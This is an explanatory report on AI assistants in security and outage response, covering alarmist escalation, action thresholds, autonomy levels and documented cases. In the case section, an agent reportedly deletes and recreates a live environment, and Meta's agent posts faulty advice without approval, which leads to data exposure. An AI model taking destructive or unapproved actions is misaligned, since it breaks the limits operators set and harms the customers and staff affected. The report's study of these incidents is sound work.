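# AI assistants in live incident response: do they overstate severity and recommend too much?

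## What do AI assistants do during an incident, and what would count as alarmist?

In computing, an incident is an event that harms or threatens a system or its users and needs a coordinated response. Some incidents are attacks, such as a break-in with a stolen password. Others are outages, in which a service slows down or stops because of a software fault, a bad configuration or a lack of capacity. A security operations centre (SOC) watches for attacks and responds to them. Site reliability engineering (SRE) teams keep online services running and deal with outages.

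Both kinds of team now use AI assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge warnings, look for causes, suggest fixes and sometimes carry them out. An assistant that overstates a danger can wake people unnecessarily or take a working service offline, while one that understates it can leave an attacker inside the network.

### A security incident from alert to closure

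According to *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026), the core work of every security operations center (SOC) is to collect data, detect possible threats in it, triage the alerts, investigate those that matter and respond to the real ones. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) gives a paraphrased record of an incident at Google, an intrusion into a rented cloud machine.

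The incident began when a detection system picked up abusive behaviour on the machine and raised an alert, an automatic notice that a monitoring rule has matched. The analyst then triaged the alert, which means making the first judgement on whether to close it or pass it on. The analyst saw a spike in network traffic, started a mitigation tool and then confirmed that an intruder had got in.

Most alerts go no further than triage. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as junior analysts. Most alerts in this kind of work come from harmless events that happen to match a detection rule, so the base rate, the share of all alerts that are real, is low. The analysts still had to look up each network address in several systems to find out which device and person it belonged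 to. Deciding whether the event was an attack took only a small part of the time.

When an alert looks real, the organisation assigns it a severity level, often on a scale that starts at SEV-1 (among the most serious) and runs downwards. The level determines who gets called and how fast. Escalation means passing an alert to more senior people or raising an incident's severity level, and many organisations tell staff to do this early, on incomplete evidence. A large incident also has an incident commander, who assigns work, tracks what the team knows and makes the main decisions while others handle the technical side.

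The Google intrusion needed only a small response. The analyst disabled the machine and notified its owner. Disabling the machine was containment, which means limiting an attacker by steps such as isolating a machine, blocking a domain or resetting an account. The logs showed that the intruder had logged in to the most powerful account through a weak password, set up a scheduled task that downloaded a file, and used the machine to probe other computers for openings. The owner deleted the machine, and the analyst added a summary and closed the ticket.

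Responders can use an AI assistant at several of these points. For triage, Banstola and colleagues built and deployed an agent (a language model that calls tools in a loop) that reads the ticket, queries the logs, checks outside addresses against threat databases, traces the device and drafts a report. It cannot alter any of the SOC's systems, and the analyst decides how to close the ticket. Analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of the cases where they ran it. This is good evidence that they found it useful, but weaker evidence that its verdicts were right, because a small group of experienced analysts chose when to use it and nobody ran a controlled comparison.

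Kramer and colleagues tested the summaries written after an incident, which go to auditors, lawyers and the people affected. They gave 50 closed incidents to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, and asked Google security analysts to compare its summaries with the human-written originals. In 211 comparisons, the analysts found that the model had left out important details in 35% of cases and introduced factual errors in 42%. When analysts edited the model's drafts, two reviewers preferred the result to the original 77% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the tickets they summarize can still contain early guesses that later evidence overturned, because analysts write down hypotheses as they work. A summary that repeats such a guess as fact can make the incident look worse or milder than it was.

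### A service outage from page to postmortem

An outage follows a similar course, with more pressure to act before anyone understands the problem. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) walks through a simulated outage. Gemini CLI is a text-based tool that connects Google's Gemini model to other software, including Google's internal systems.

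The engineer on duty receives a page, an urgent alert that Google's SREs typically have five minutes to acknowledge. The first aim is remediation, action meant to restore a system, such as a restart, a rollback to an earlier version or a configuration change. Google's engineers call quick remediation "mitigation" and often apply it before they know what broke. In the simulation, the assistant fetches the alert's details, looks for measurements that changed together, searches the logs and recommends restarting the affected job. The engineer reads the plan, finds it sound and approves it.

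The restart fails. The assistant then finds that no other job in the cluster of machines is failing, which suggests the problem is in the service's own program or settings rather than the shared infrastructure. The engineer directs it to the source code, and in under two minutes it traces the fault to a logic error in a recent configuration change. It drafts a fix for the engineer to review, and the service recovers after the fix is deployed. Finally, the assistant assembles a timeline for the postmortem, a review that records what happened and what to change without blaming individuals. It also writes the first draft and files the follow-up tasks.

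This is a company's demonstration of its own product, so it shows where an assistant fits in but not how often it is right. The same applies to the example that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses to present its agent. In that example, an alarm goes off because a website is returning errors. Within five minutes the agent has blamed an overloaded database, linked the overload to a recent code change and suggested either undoing the change or buying more database capacity. Palcuie, a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, gives a more guarded view in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* Palcuie rates language models as superhuman at reading logs and traces, but finds that they still struggle to tell a cause from something that merely happened at the same time.

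Advice given after an outage also affects how many alarms a team will face later. AWS says its agent may recommend, for example, tightening an alarm on a critical login system from 15 failures in 20 minutes to 3 failures in 5 minutes. The new setting would catch a real outage sooner, but it would also set off the alarm more often for failures that would have cleared up by themselves.

Some vendors want to automate the coordination as well. In December 2026, NeuBird introduced a product in which an AI agent acts as incident commander and calls in people when it needs their judgement, according to *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), which draws on an interview with NeuBird's president. There is little evidence of how well this works beyond the company's own statements.

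### Assistants that read and agents that act

The harm an alarmist assistant can do depends on whether it can change anything. A read-only assistant that overstates a problem does harm only if someone believes it, while an agent with permission to change production, the live systems that customers use, can do the harm itself.

Google runs both kinds. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe a read-only system called AI Alert, which takes about two minutes to attach evidence and possible causes to an alert before a person sees it. A separate system, AI Operator, may take action to stop an outage. They warn that a mistaken agent can spread damage faster and further than a human operator, and that automation which reacts to anomalies can amplify a problem or set off further failures. They sort systems into five levels according to who does what:

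| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Directs a response of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3 | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4 | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Commercial products have been adding functions listed lower in this table. AWS released a preview of its DevOps Agent on 2 December 2025 and the full version on 31 March 2026, describing it at the time as a tool that investigates incidents and recommends fixes. The tool, now called Ops Agent, can also change a customer's infrastructure. It shows the exact operation, its target and how to undo the change, and AWS states that nothing runs until a person approves.

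Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent leaves more of the choice to the customer. In Review mode, the default for incidents, it proposes an action and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it acts and reports what it did. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it act alone on the patterns that staff always approve. A third mode, ReadOnly, is for agents that should only monitor. In the other two modes, according to Microsoft, the agent can run any command that the Azure command-line tool accepts.

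Research has not kept pace with these permissions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 publications and standards on language models in network and IT operations. It found comparatively strong evidence for assistants that read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run without supervision.

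### How widely teams use them

The best figures for security teams come from SANS Institute, a training organisation that surveys the profession every year. In its *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of the 444 respondents reported using AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% had made the tools part of a defined workflow, so 43% were using them outside one. "Machine learning" also includes older detection software, so the share of teams with a language-model assistant is probably lower than 79%.

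A second SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), found that active use of AI in cybersecurity rose from 50% of respondents in 2025 to 78% in 2026. Incident investigation was the most common use, at 47%, and 39% reported automated incident response. The tools respondents named most often were Microsoft Copilot (53%), ChatGPT (42%) and Google's security products (37%). Asked how mature their deployment was, 27% chose "mature production" and 7% chose "fully autonomous", which the survey defined as running with very little oversight.

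The same survey also found that the share of respondents who saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% to 63%. The complaints Bromiley lists include both false alarms and difficulty recognising new threats. The survey is not fully independent, since Bromiley works for a security company and SANS Institute (2026) names 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft. Still, a sponsor that sells AI tools has little to gain from a finding that the tools often fail.

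Two quite different sources suggest that most organizations limit what AI can do without human approval. In a survey by the security vendor Darktrace, 14% of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% required human approval and 13% used it only for recommendations. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, December 2026) reports that most businesses still have a person review an agent's critical decisions, though this covers all kinds of work, not only incidents.

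The figures for operations teams are poorer and come from companies that sell monitoring software. *SRE teams take on wider AI oversight in production* (Tarre, 2026) reports a Dynatrace survey of 919 IT leaders, which found that half of the SRE respondents use AI tools for automated incident work. *AI in observability in 2026* (Grafana Labs, 2026) reports the opinions of more than 1,300 practitioners, so it doesn't measure use. Of these, 91% saw value in AI that helps find a root cause and 77% in AI that acts autonomously.

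### What counts as alarmist

Alarmist escalation covers over-escalation and the overreaction that can follow. Over-escalation means rating an alert or incident as more serious than the available evidence supports. For example, an assistant over-escalates if it rates an incident as SEV-1, a breach of the whole company, when the logs show an intruder on one test machine and no trace of the intruder anywhere else.

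Overreaction is containment or remediation that is wider, earlier or harder to undo than the evidence supports. With the same logs, disconnecting the test machine would be proportionate, but wiping it before copying the evidence on it would be an overreaction, as would locking every employee's account.

Over-diagnosis means reporting a fault in a healthy system. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that monitoring software can easily mistake a feature launch, or an ordinary shift in traffic, for a failure. An assistant over-diagnoses if it announces an outage because visits doubled after a launch, even though every page loads normally. It may then assign the nonexistent fault a severity level and recommend a fix, so over-diagnosis can lead to the other two errors.

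A recommendation can be wrong without being alarmist. The restart in Google's simulation did not work, but it was a standard measure aimed at a single failing job and a sensible first attempt given the symptoms. Assistants can also blame the wrong component while judging the severity correctly, or understate the severity by calling a real attack harmless.

An alarm can also be reasonable but false. For example, an administrator's account might log in at three in the morning from an unfamiliar country and install an unknown program on a payroll server. The assistant recommends isolating the server, and an hour later a contractor explains that the work was authorised. The advice was still sound, because the evidence pointed to an attack and staff could reconnect the server in minutes. Conversely, an assistant that rated every alert SEV-1 would sometimes be right, even though its ratings would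 be worthless.

To judge an assistant fairly, we therefore have to consider what it could have known at the time and how much harm its advice could do. The action threshold combines the two. It is the probability of a real incident above which an action's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Isolating a spare laptop has a low threshold and shutting down a hospital's network has a very high one, so the same evidence can justify isolating the laptop when shutting down the network would be an overreaction.

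A false positive is a benign event that a person or tool treats as a threat or a fault. Only 17% of respondents to Bromiley's survey formally track their AI tools' false positive rate.

A missed attack is a real attack that triage closes as benign. No more than 25% of teams track the share of real threats their tools catch, which means many could not tell whether their assistant errs toward missed attacks or false alarms.

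Calibration is how closely an adviser's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated assistant rates alerts as 80% likely to be attacks, about 80% of them are attacks. For agents, calibration also covers how closely their readiness to act matches how often their actions are correct.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated adviser without checking it against other evidence. It can lead responders to shut down a system needlessly because the assistant overstated the severity, or to close a ticket while the attacker is still inside because the assistant mistakenly rated the activity benign.

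## When is it right to escalate on weak evidence?

Published guides to incident response mostly advise teams to raise the alarm before they are sure what is wrong. They are more cautious about containment, where some contradict each other. Comparing the possible harms explains most of this difference and gives a standard for judging an AI assistant's advice.

### Declaring an incident early

Declaring an incident starts the organisation's response process and puts someone in charge. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter in the first edition of *Site Reliability Engineering*, recommends declaring early because closing a small incident is easier than organising a response hours into a growing problem. The chapter's team declares an incident if fixing the problem needs a second team, if customers can see the outage, or if an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it. An engineer can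 check all three conditions without knowing the cause of the problem.

Google's *Incident Response*, from a companion workbook, describes a case in which a team never declared an incident. In May 2017 a developer noticed that Google Home smart speakers were fetching voice-recognition files every 30 minutes instead of once a day. The developer stopped the software release responsible, which had reached 25% of users. The team then blamed a known bug that explained only part of the traffic, raised the limit on requests and resumed the release. When the release reached every device on 3 June, users lost half of their requests. The support team gave the problem top priority only on 4 June, nearly two weeks after the first sign. Google believes that declaring an incident would have prevented the misunderstandings between two groups of developers that kept them from finding the cause. It adds that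 managed incidents get resolved faster in its experience, but it gives no figures.

PagerDuty, a company that sells software for alerting engineers, says in *Severity Levels* that a responder who cannot decide between two levels should treat the incident as the higher one and leave the argument for the postmortem. Any employee can start the response process, and in *What is an Incident?* the company tells those who are unsure whether a response is needed to start one anyway.

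The usual justification is that escalating unnecessarily does much less harm than escalating too late. PagerDuty's *Incident Severity Classification* argues that calling in extra people for a while is far less risky than responding slowly to a critical incident. Great Circle's *When to Declare an Incident* (2026) says a false alarm takes a few minutes of a few people's time and gives them some practice. Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by measurements, and both consider only one false alarm at a time. A team that responds to twenty false alarms a week loses much more time, and its members may stop trusting the alarm.

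Government guidance calls for more evidence. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations define in advance what counts as an incident. They should apply those criteria to what they know and assume about the activity, and consider known false positives before declaring an incident. Staff should then verify that an incident has occurred and estimate its severity. They might weigh how critical the affected system is, what data is at stake and how far the attack has progressed. The guidance also warns that a team that looks only superficially for other affected machines may underestimate the incident and leave the attacker active elsewhere.

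Under the *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, federal civilian agencies follow the incident playbook when they have confirmed malicious activity and have either declared a major incident or cannot yet reasonably rule one out. They can be unsure how large the attack is, but they should already know that it is an attack. PagerDuty's rule also allows doubt about whether there is an attack at all.

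### Choosing containment

Containment can stop an attacker, but it can also interrupt customers' work or destroy evidence. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, the 2012 edition that Nelson and colleagues replaced, lists six criteria for choosing a containment strategy:

- the damage or theft that could occur
- the need to preserve evidence
- the effect on services
- the time and resources the strategy requires
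- how completely it would work
- how long it would stay in place

AWS's *Containment*, a page in the company's security guide for customers, still refers to this list.

The 2012 guide also warns that containment can cause damage. For example, a compromised machine might run a malicious program that regularly contacts another computer. If a responder disconnects the machine, the failed contact may trigger the program to encrypt or overwrite the whole disk.

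Nelson and colleagues give less practical detail because they think such detail changes too quickly for a fixed document. They suggest letting security software perform some containment automatically, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, while still letting staff choose actions manually. They also call it dangerous to delay containment to watch an attacker, who could use the time to break into other systems.

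CISA says that a partial response can alert attackers, who then change their methods to avoid detection, but that waiting for a full picture leaves the attackers inside the network. It tells teams to consider both risks and lets each team decide how to balance them.

In its guidance on security crises, Google favours investigating before acting. In an outage with no attacker, engineers can undo a bad change first and study it later. During an attack, the attacker may be watching the response, and Google warns that trying to fix the system before completing an investigation can be catastrophic. Its list of common mistakes includes locking accounts or changing passwords before the investigation is complete, and taking systems offline before the team understands the full scope of the attack. An attacker who notices the response may go quiet and keep a hidden way in, or destroy as much as possible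 before leaving. Google makes an exception for an imminent and clearly identifiable danger to vital data, systems or lives. Shutting a system down may then be right, though executives usually make that decision.

Google illustrates its approach with a hypothetical case. At noon, an engineer reports an unfamiliar account in one of the company's cloud projects. The security team suspects that someone has taken over an employee's account, assumes the worst and declares an incident. It investigates until the following afternoon, discovers that the intruder only wanted to mine cryptocurrency at the company's expense, and then shuts the intruder out. The team escalates on a suspicion but waits more than a day to contain the intrusion. The harmless ending makes this approach look better than it is, since an intruder copying customer records would have had the same extra day.

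PagerDuty's *Security Incident* puts the steps in the opposite order. Responders should first stop the attack "via any means necessary", which could mean shutting down servers or even a data centre, and reconstruct what happened afterwards. To preserve evidence, they should copy the disks and avoid deleting machines. The two companies disagree partly because PagerDuty's checklist starts with an attack in progress, while Google is mainly concerned with a targeted intrusion of unknown extent. An AI assistant could cite a respected guide for either shutting a server down or leaving it running, so a citation alone does not make its advice proportionate.

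Google encourages engineers to act on partial knowledge during outages. It recommends "generic mitigations", standard measures such as undoing a recent release or steering traffic away from a failing region. Its workbook describes an outage that stopped European customers from creating new clusters (groups of machines) for 6 hours and 40 minutes. The team had a plausible cause at 9:56 a.m. but did not end the outage until 12:11 p.m. Google estimates that returning all the software images to a known good version would have ended it by 10 a.m. It admits that such measures are "blunt instruments" that may disrupt the service in other ways.

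Acting quickly also requires coordination. In a fictional outage in *Managing Incidents*, an engineer who feels certain of a fix applies it without telling the person in charge, and the last working servers restart and fail. To prevent this, Google lets only the operations team change the system during an incident. An AI agent that applied its own fix while engineers applied theirs would create the same hazard.

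### The action threshold

We can state these trade-offs exactly with a simple model. Let p be the probability that an alert reflects a real incident, F the loss from acting when nothing is wrong, and M the extra loss from failing to act when the incident is real. The right decision counts as zero loss in either case.

| | The incident is real | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | F |
| Do not act | M | 0 |

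On average, acting costs (1 − p) × F and not acting costs p × M. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to **p > F / (F + M)**.

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in dollars, hours or any other common unit.

Deciding whether to escalate also requires estimating p. Because real incidents are rare, even an excellent detector can flag mostly harmless alerts. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 alerts are real, and that a detector catches 99% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.9 real alerts and 99.9 harmless ones (1% of 9,990), so the probability that a flagged alert is real is 9.9 / 109.8, or about 9%.

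An assistant that called every flagged alert a probable attack would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, even though the detector seems 99% accurate. But if it dismissed them all because each was probably harmless, it would miss almost all the attacks.

Suppose that a missed incident does 500 units of harm and a needless page does 1. Paging someone is then justified if the probability of a real incident is above 1 / 501, or about 0.2%, and a flagged alert is far above that. Needlessly isolating a production server does 100 units of harm, because customers lose a service they were using. The threshold for isolation is therefore 100 / 600, or about 16.7%. The same alert is well below that, so it doesn't justify taking the server offline.

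More evidence can change this. Suppose the on-call responder finds an independent sign, such as a login from a known criminal network, that is ten times more likely in an attack than in a harmless event. The odds of an attack rise from about 1:10 to about 1:1, a probability of about 50%, and isolation is justified.

The totals for all 10,000 alerts show how much the order of steps matters. For the last row, the second sign appears in 80% of attacks and 8% of harmless events.

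| Policy | Cost of needless actions | Cost of missed incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alert | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Page a person for every alert | 9,990 | 0 | 9,990 |
| Page a person for each flagged alert | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Isolate the server for each flagged alert | 9,990 | 50 | 10,040 |
| Isolate only when the second sign is present too | 799 | 1,040 | 1,839 |

Isolating a server for every flagged alert costs twice as much as ignoring all the alerts, even though it stops nearly every attack. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of paging because it treats each action as if it prevented the whole loss. A page prevents loss only if the person who answers it finds and contains the attack. Its main value is that it provides the second piece of evidence at low cost.

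The model also explains why the guides can favour early declaration without favouring early containment. Declaring an incident causes little disruption, and a team can withdraw the declaration within minutes. Containment is often much more disruptive, and some of its effects are hard to undo. "When in doubt, assume the worst" is a sound rule for calling people, but an assistant that also applies it to containment tends to overreact. The threshold can be higher still for PagerDuty's most drastic option, shutting down a data centre. If the shutdown would do ten times as much harm as the attack, the threshold is 91%.

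Severity levels can blur this distinction. PagerDuty tells responders to round an uncertain severity up, and it also allows riskier actions at higher levels. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they can allow a risky action just because the severity was uncertain. Suppose a responder or an assistant rounds an incident up and then treats the new label as a fact, estimating the loss from inaction at 5,000 units instead of 500. The threshold for isolating the server drops from 16.7% to 2%, and an alert with a 9% chance of being real now seems to justify it, even though nobody has learned anything new about the incident. To avoid this, a team can use the rounded-up level to decide whom to call, but base any shutdown on a fresh assessment of the evidence.

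### Where the model falls short

Nobody knows F and M precisely during an incident. If the loss from a missed attack could be anywhere from 100 to 5,000 units, the threshold for isolating the server could be anywhere from 50% to 2%, and a 9% alert falls inside that range. The threshold for paging someone stays at or below 1%. Paging is therefore justified even if the estimates are far off, but whether to isolate the server can depend entirely on them.

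The consequences also vary between organisations. Google gives the example of the same ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, reaching three companies. One allows only approved programs to run, so a single engineer can handle the alert. Another automatically wipes and replaces its infected test machines. The third has few defences and may have to rebuild critical systems. An assistant given the alert but no information about these defences cannot tell a routine task from a crisis. Google advises responders to use such facts to work out the highest *likely* level of risk, which is a more demanding standard than the worst imaginable outcome.

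Containment may also prevent only part of the loss. If isolating the server would save only 300 of the 500 units, because the attacker has already copied some of the data, then 300 replaces M and the threshold rises from 16.7% to 25%. The saving is smaller still if the attacker destroys files on being discovered.

Early containment can be the better choice when delay would add to the damage. Suppose that ransomware is spreading quickly and a missed attack would do 2,000 units of damage. The threshold for isolation is then 4.8%, so an alert with a 9% chance of being real justifies it. Checking for the second sign first would still be better on average, because it would avoid most of the needless isolations, but only if the wait added less than about 660 units of damage to a real attack. A two-minute log search would often meet this condition, but a day-long investigation of fast-moving ransomware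 would not. Google observes that reviews of security incidents rarely find that a response five minutes earlier would have helped, though in exceptional cases those minutes could matter.

Finally, alerts are not independent, because one faulty software update or one attacker can set off hundreds of them. The calculation that raised the probability from 9% to 50% works only if the second sign adds new information. If two tools agree because they read the same log entry, the probability stays near 9%. The same is true when an assistant rereads an alert and describes it in more urgent language.

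The base rate can also change quickly. If an attacker is already known to be in the network and 1 in 100 alerts is real instead of 1 in 1,000, the same detector's flags are right half the time. Isolating on the first flag may then be correct, and an assistant that still used the ordinary base rate would act too slowly. According to the 2012 NIST guide, a crashed server or an altered file may result from human error, but it is still reasonable to suspect an incident and act accordingly.

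### Deadlines for telling outsiders

Some organisations cannot wait for good evidence because the law sets a deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires organisations it classes as essential or important to report significant incidents to a national response team or another authority. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people or companies. Staff therefore have to consider possible harm as well as harm that has already occurred.

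The directive spreads the report over several steps:

| Deadline | What the organisation must provide |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware of the significant incident | An early warning, with any suspicion of a malicious cause or possible effects in other countries |
| 72 hours after becoming aware of it | A notification with a first assessment of severity and impact |
| One month after the notification | A final report with the likely cause and the measures taken |

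If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of handling the incident. Providers of trust services, such as electronic signatures, have only 24 hours to submit the full notification when an incident affects those services.

This design follows the same logic as declaring early. The first message can be brief and tentative, and the organisation can correct it two days later. The directive states that notifying does not by itself increase an organisation's liability. An unnecessary early warning therefore takes up mainly staff time, both at the organisation and the authority, which should reply within 24 hours where possible. It does more harm as more people hear about it. Organisations must, where appropriate, tell customers about significant incidents likely to affect their service, and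 authorities can inform the public after consulting the organisation.

By contrast, the main US rule for publicly traded companies starts the deadline when a company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In the form that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, the rule then gives the company four business days to disclose the incident on Form 8-K, a public filing for important news. The company must decide whether the incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it. It can postpone the filing if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

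An unnecessary Form 8-K can do more harm than an unnecessary NIS2 warning, because investors and customers see it at once. Amending the filing later will not reverse a sale of shares or a cancelled contract. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporation finance division, encouraged companies to use a different section of the form for incidents they had not found to be material, so that investors would not confuse them with serious ones.

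Contracts can create similar pressure. According to Google, customers often ask to be told about a potential security problem within 24 hours of detection. PagerDuty wants its staff to validate the facts before it makes any public statement, but hopes to do so within a few days. An assistant that overstates an incident could lead a company to make an unnecessary public announcement, and one that understates it could cause the company to miss a legal deadline. A private warning that the company can correct needs much less evidence than a statement to investors.

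## What do the documented cases show?

Public accounts of an AI tool's judgement contributing to an outage or a security breach are rare, and most leave out what information the tool had at the time. Four cases have enough detail to examine. Three happened inside technology companies and the fourth at a school, where a camera system wrongly flagged a student as carrying a gun. The school case concerns physical security, and the AI was an image detector rather than a language model.

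| Case | What the AI tool did | Who let the action go ahead | Reported harm | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Reportedly deleted and recreated a working environment | An engineer, with no second reviewer | A 13-hour interruption to one service in one region | Excessive remedy, if the press account is right |
| Meta, March 2026 | Posted faulty technical advice on a forum | The employee who followed it | Nearly two hours in which staff could see data they had no right to see | Wrong advice |
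| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Gave advice based on an outdated wiki | The engineer who followed it | An outage of unstated length | Wrong advice |
| Kenwood High School, October 2025 | Flagged a possible gun in a camera image | A principal and the police, after reviewers had cancelled the alert | Police held a student at gunpoint | False positive, then overreaction by people |

In the three company cases, there is no public evidence that the tool overstated how serious an incident was.

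### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, an interruption hit Cost Explorer, the AWS service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

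A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in at least two outages, engineers had let an agent "resolve an issue without intervention". The other outage involved Amazon Q Developer. Neither The Decoder nor Amazon says what the issue was in the Cost Explorer case or how serious Kiro judged it to be. The Financial Times also reported that the tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that in both cases the engineers could make changes without a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

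Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. Someone had incorrectly set up a role (a set of permissions), and Amazon says the same problem could arise with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It told CRN that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

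Much of Amazon's post is compatible with the newspaper's account. Amazon explains that a badly configured role allowed the tool to delete the environment, while the unnamed employees describe what the tool chose to do. Amazon does not discuss why the tool chose deletion as the best fix, and the role's configuration does not explain it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same thing, but one case is not enough to establish whether AI tools choose drastic fixes more often than people do. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has given no figures for comparison.

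After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production. The new rule seems to be weak evidence against Amazon's claim that the cause was simply user error, because a second reviewer can catch mistakes made by people as well as by software. The Decoder considers the rule harder to reconcile with that claim.

If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro probably overreacted by rebuilding from scratch, but a 13-hour outage does not by itself prove that the plan looked unreasonable beforehand. Rebuilding is a normal way to repair a disposable test environment, but it is riskier for a service that customers are using. Suppose a narrower fix takes 10 minutes to try and does no harm if it fails. If rebuilding will take 13 hours, or 780 minutes, trying the narrower fix first saves time on average if its chance of working is above 10 / 780, or about 1.3%. If rebuilding is expected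 to take only 30 minutes, that chance must be above 33%. To judge Kiro's choice, we would have to know how long the rebuild should have taken and what else the agent had tried.

### Faulty advice at Meta and Amazon

The Meta case began when an employee posted an ordinary technical question on an internal forum. The Information, which saw an incident report and internal messages, reported that a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question. The agent resembled OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's software. Meta's agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

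The employee who had asked the question then followed the advice, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). For almost two hours, engineers could see employee and user data they were not authorized to see. There was reportedly no evidence that anyone took advantage of this. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at more than two hours.

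Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale. That rating does not look alarmist, because exposing user data can do serious harm even if nobody turns out to have used it. Other security problems reportedly added to the severity. The rating is hard to compare with other companies' ratings, since Sev 1 is reportedly the top level on Amazon's scale.

Accounts of the Meta incident differ on how much blame the agent deserves. The Information calls it a "rogue" agent whose unapproved action led to the exposure. Meta confirmed the incident but told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026). According to Futurism, a spokesperson also stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself. Both accounts can be true, because the agent was at fault for posting without permission, but a person took the step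 that exposed the data.

In this case, someone followed wrong advice from the agent. Nobody had declared an incident when the agent answered, and none of these reports describes the agent raising an alarm. Futurism quotes a description of the advice as containing "inaccurate information", which is too vague to show whether the advice was also more drastic than the question required. The case still matters for incident response because it shows that an assistant can contribute to a serious breach without touching the affected system. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. Kairinos has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the events in this case support what he said.

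Amazon's shopping site had a similar problem that month. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents in one week. In the longest, shoppers could not check out, see their account information or view prices for six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document staff had prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was deleted before the meeting.

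Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Yet in the same post Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. The two statements are consistent only if "cause" means whatever let the error spread. In the ordinary sense, the bad advice, the engineer's decision to follow it, and the weak limits on the damage were all causes.

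According to documents obtained by CNBC, Amazon executive Dave Treadwell told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and says the meeting was a routine review. It also says the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims.

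Amazon has not said which incident the advice contributed to. The headline of Roytburg's article links the advice to the site's crashes in general, but Amazon's account gives no reason to blame it for the six-hour failure. It is unclear whether the engineer was responding to an incident or making a routine change. This case is therefore classified like Meta's, as wrong advice with no sign of overstated severity.

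The outdated wiki points to a risk in live incidents, because response teams also rely on written procedures. An assistant can read a page correctly and still give bad advice if the page is no longer true. An old procedure might lead it to recommend too much, such as restarting a server that has since become essential, or too little, such as ignoring an alert that was harmless when someone wrote the page.

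### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

The school case comes closest to alarmist escalation, although people did most of the escalating. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland, was sitting outside with friends after football practice. Omnilert, a system that searches the school district's camera images for guns, flagged him as possibly carrying one.

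Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
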